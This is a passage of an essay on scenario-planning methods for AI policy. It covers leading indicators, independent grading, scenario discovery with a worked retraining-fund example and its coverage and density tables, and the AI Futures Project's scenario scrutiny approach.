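Scenarios can stay in use long after events have ruled them out. Authors can prevent this by listing early signs for each scenario, with dates and a named source for the figures. For example, Sarma and colleagues say planners should rethink any plan that depends on slow progress if AI can complete, without help, software projects that last several weeks, or if it does more than half of AI research.

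A sign that a scenario is coming true is useful only if it is much more likely in that scenario than in the others. If two scenarios seem equally likely, seeing a sign that has a 60% chance of appearing in one and a 50% chance in the other raises the first one's probability only from 50% to about 55%. Rising company spending on AI is a poor sign because it would happen in almost any scenario except a slump.

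Authors can also ask forecasters how likely the signs are. The forecasting platform Metaculus and FLI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, identified about 20 important indicators and wrote questions about the policies that might affect them. Around 20 people took part in their workshop, but on average only five or six answered each question, and the organisers warned readers not to treat the results as authoritative.

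When the end date arrives, someone other than the authors should grade the set against what happened. Even if the scenarios have no probabilities, the grader can check whether the outcome on each axis fell inside the set's range and whether any scenario had roughly the right combination of outcomes. The grader should also record how wide the range was, because otherwise authors could get full marks by including everything from stagnation to superintelligence. One set has too few outcomes to show much about its authors' skill, so the grades become useful only after several sets have been graded.

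### Scenario discovery

In all of these practices, authors still choose a few futures and then test policies in them. Scenario discovery reverses the order. Robert Lempert, Benjamin Bryant and others at RAND developed it in the 2000s for problems such as planning California's water supply, and it works like this:

1. The analysts choose a policy and decide what counts as failure.
2. They list the factors they are unsure about and the range of values each could take.
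3. They run a computer model of the policy in many combinations of those values, often hundreds or thousands.
4. They mark each run as a success or a failure.
5. An algorithm searches for a simple description that fits many of the failures and few of the successes.
6. The analysts turn that description into a scenario and ask how likely it would have to be before they should change the policy.

In an invented example, a government sets up a fund to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. The fund fails if it has to turn many of them away. Analysts consider three speeds of AI progress, three levels of adoption, and two access regimes, open (anyone can use the best AI) and restricted (only some companies can). That makes 18 futures (3 × 3 × 2), and the fund fails in seven of them.

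| Adoption | Slow AI progress | Medium AI progress | Fast AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Works | Works | Works |
| Medium | Works | Works | Fails under both access regimes |
| High | Fails only if access is restricted | Fails under both access regimes | Fails under both access regimes |

The analysts could describe the failures as "high adoption". Six futures fit this description, and the fund fails in five of them. Two measures help the analysts compare this description with others. Coverage is the share of all failures that fit the description, here five out of seven, or 71%. Density is the share of futures fitting the description in which the fund fails, here five out of six, or 83%.

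| Description | Futures included | Failures included | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High adoption | 6 | 5 | 71% | 83% |
| Fast progress | 6 | 4 | 57% | 67% |
| Restricted access | 9 | 4 | 57% | 44% |
| High adoption with medium or fast progress | 4 | 4 | 57% | 100% |
| High adoption at any speed, or medium adoption with fast progress | 8 | 7 | 100% | 88% |

The last description scores better than "high adoption" on both measures but is harder to remember. With thousands of runs and a dozen factors, descriptions can become too complicated for ministers to use, so analysts often choose a simpler one even if it scores lower.

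Scenario discovery makes it harder to favour a future by accident. High adoption is in the set because the fund fails there, not because it made a good story or won a vote. In this example, the method also shows that the government should watch the number of companies using AI more closely than the speed at which AI improves.

The 83% density would be the fund's chance of failing under high adoption only if the six futures were equally likely, and the analysts haven't estimated how likely any of them are. The figures also depend on which futures they ran. If they had left out high adoption as far-fetched, the fund would have failed in only two of the remaining 12 futures, and they might have reported that it was fairly safe.

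### How a model can carry an official future

A computer can search only the factors that somebody has put into the model. In all 18 futures in the example, people who finish retraining can find work. The analysts may never have discussed this assumption, because it was usually true of earlier technologies.

Suppose they add it as a fourth factor, so that jobs for retrained workers are either available or scarce. There are now 36 futures. If jobs are available, the fund fails in the same seven as before. If jobs are scarce, it fails in all 18, because retraining doesn't help people who can't find work afterwards. That makes 25 failures. "High adoption" now includes 11 of them, so its coverage drops from 71% to 44%. "Scarce jobs" includes 18, so its coverage is 72%, with a density of 100%.

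The main finding has changed from adoption to jobs, although the analysts used the same method correctly both times. The first version assumed an official future in which workers move from old jobs to new ones, and no number of extra runs would have revealed it. The analysts also missed it because they measured failure by the number of people the fund turned away. They would have noticed the problem sooner if they had counted the people still out of work a year after training.

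Analysts can reduce this risk by publishing a list of everything the model holds fixed, and by asking the policy's critics to name one more factor before the first run. They also need a decent model. A water agency can use decades of records on rainfall and demand, but nobody has comparable records of an economy in which AI does most mental work. Thousands of runs of a poor model may persuade officials that they have considered everything, even though all the runs rest on the modellers' original view of the world.

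### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a 2025 essay by Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, also uses retraining as an example. They propose testing a policy by writing a concrete, plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what would happen next, and whether each company and government is acting in its own interests. If nobody can write such a story, that is a bad sign for the policy.

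A writer whose scenario includes retraining has to say where office workers go once AI can do all office work. They might move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want a person. The writer then has to say whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long AI systems doing AI research will take to work out how to build capable robots. Turner and Kokotajlo think this reasoning shows that retraining is a bad answer to human-level AI. Even if they are wrong, a writer who has to answer such questions is likely to notice the assumption that the 18 futures shared.

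The method can expose other weaknesses. A call for "democratic" AI development may turn out to have no content once its supporters have to specify who decides what. A plan to beat China to AGI may not cover what the United States would do with a year's lead. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause could prevent some dangerous products, but in the world of *AI 2027* it wouldn't help a company decide whether to switch off an AI that it no longer trusts. The AI Futures Project accepts that a modest policy needn't solve the whole problem, but the policy's supporters should still describe a future in which it would make a difference, and ask how much that future differs from the one they expect.

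Most of the evidence that scrutiny works comes from the people who invented the method. While writing the story that became Plan A, they wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause, then realised that much of the technology for checking such an agreement didn't exist. They added an urgent programme to develop it, which also changed what they recommended that governments do first. A short list of proposals could easily have left out that programme.

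The AI Futures Project lists several risks of writing scenarios. Readers may argue about details that don't matter, because a story doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of. A busy official may not have time to read it. Authors may become more confident because they have written so much, even though they skipped over the difficult parts. The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk may be that people attach too much weight to one story. It advises authors to choose policies that would also work in other futures and to write several stories with different starting points.

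Writing a story in which a policy succeeds is also an easy test to pass. The retraining fund works in 11 of the 18 futures, so a supporter could set the story in one of those and write it honestly and well. Turner and Kokotajlo say passing isn't enough, and compare the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. The test would be harder if a critic chose the starting conditions, which scenario discovery could supply. The supporter would then have to explain how the fund would work if adoption were high.

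Readers on the AI Futures Project's blog raised two more objections. One thought writers shouldn't assume that governments follow their interests, because leaders often act on ego or impulse. The reply was that a plan may rely on a leader behaving irrationally, as long as its authors give reasons to expect it. Another reader pointed out that every story assumes somebody has the authority to pause, check or punish, and that a policy can look workable only because the writer has invented that authority. Writers could address this by naming who makes each important decision and under which law.

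Plan A shows that a long story can still have a large gap. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast in August 2026 that the story simply assumes the government follows the authors' recommendations. He also said he might regret the plot, in which almost nothing important happens until the United States and China reach a deal. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first, because it would be easier to pass and would make a deal with China more likely. He said this less than a month after he and his co-authors published Plan A, on which they had spent most of their time for a year.
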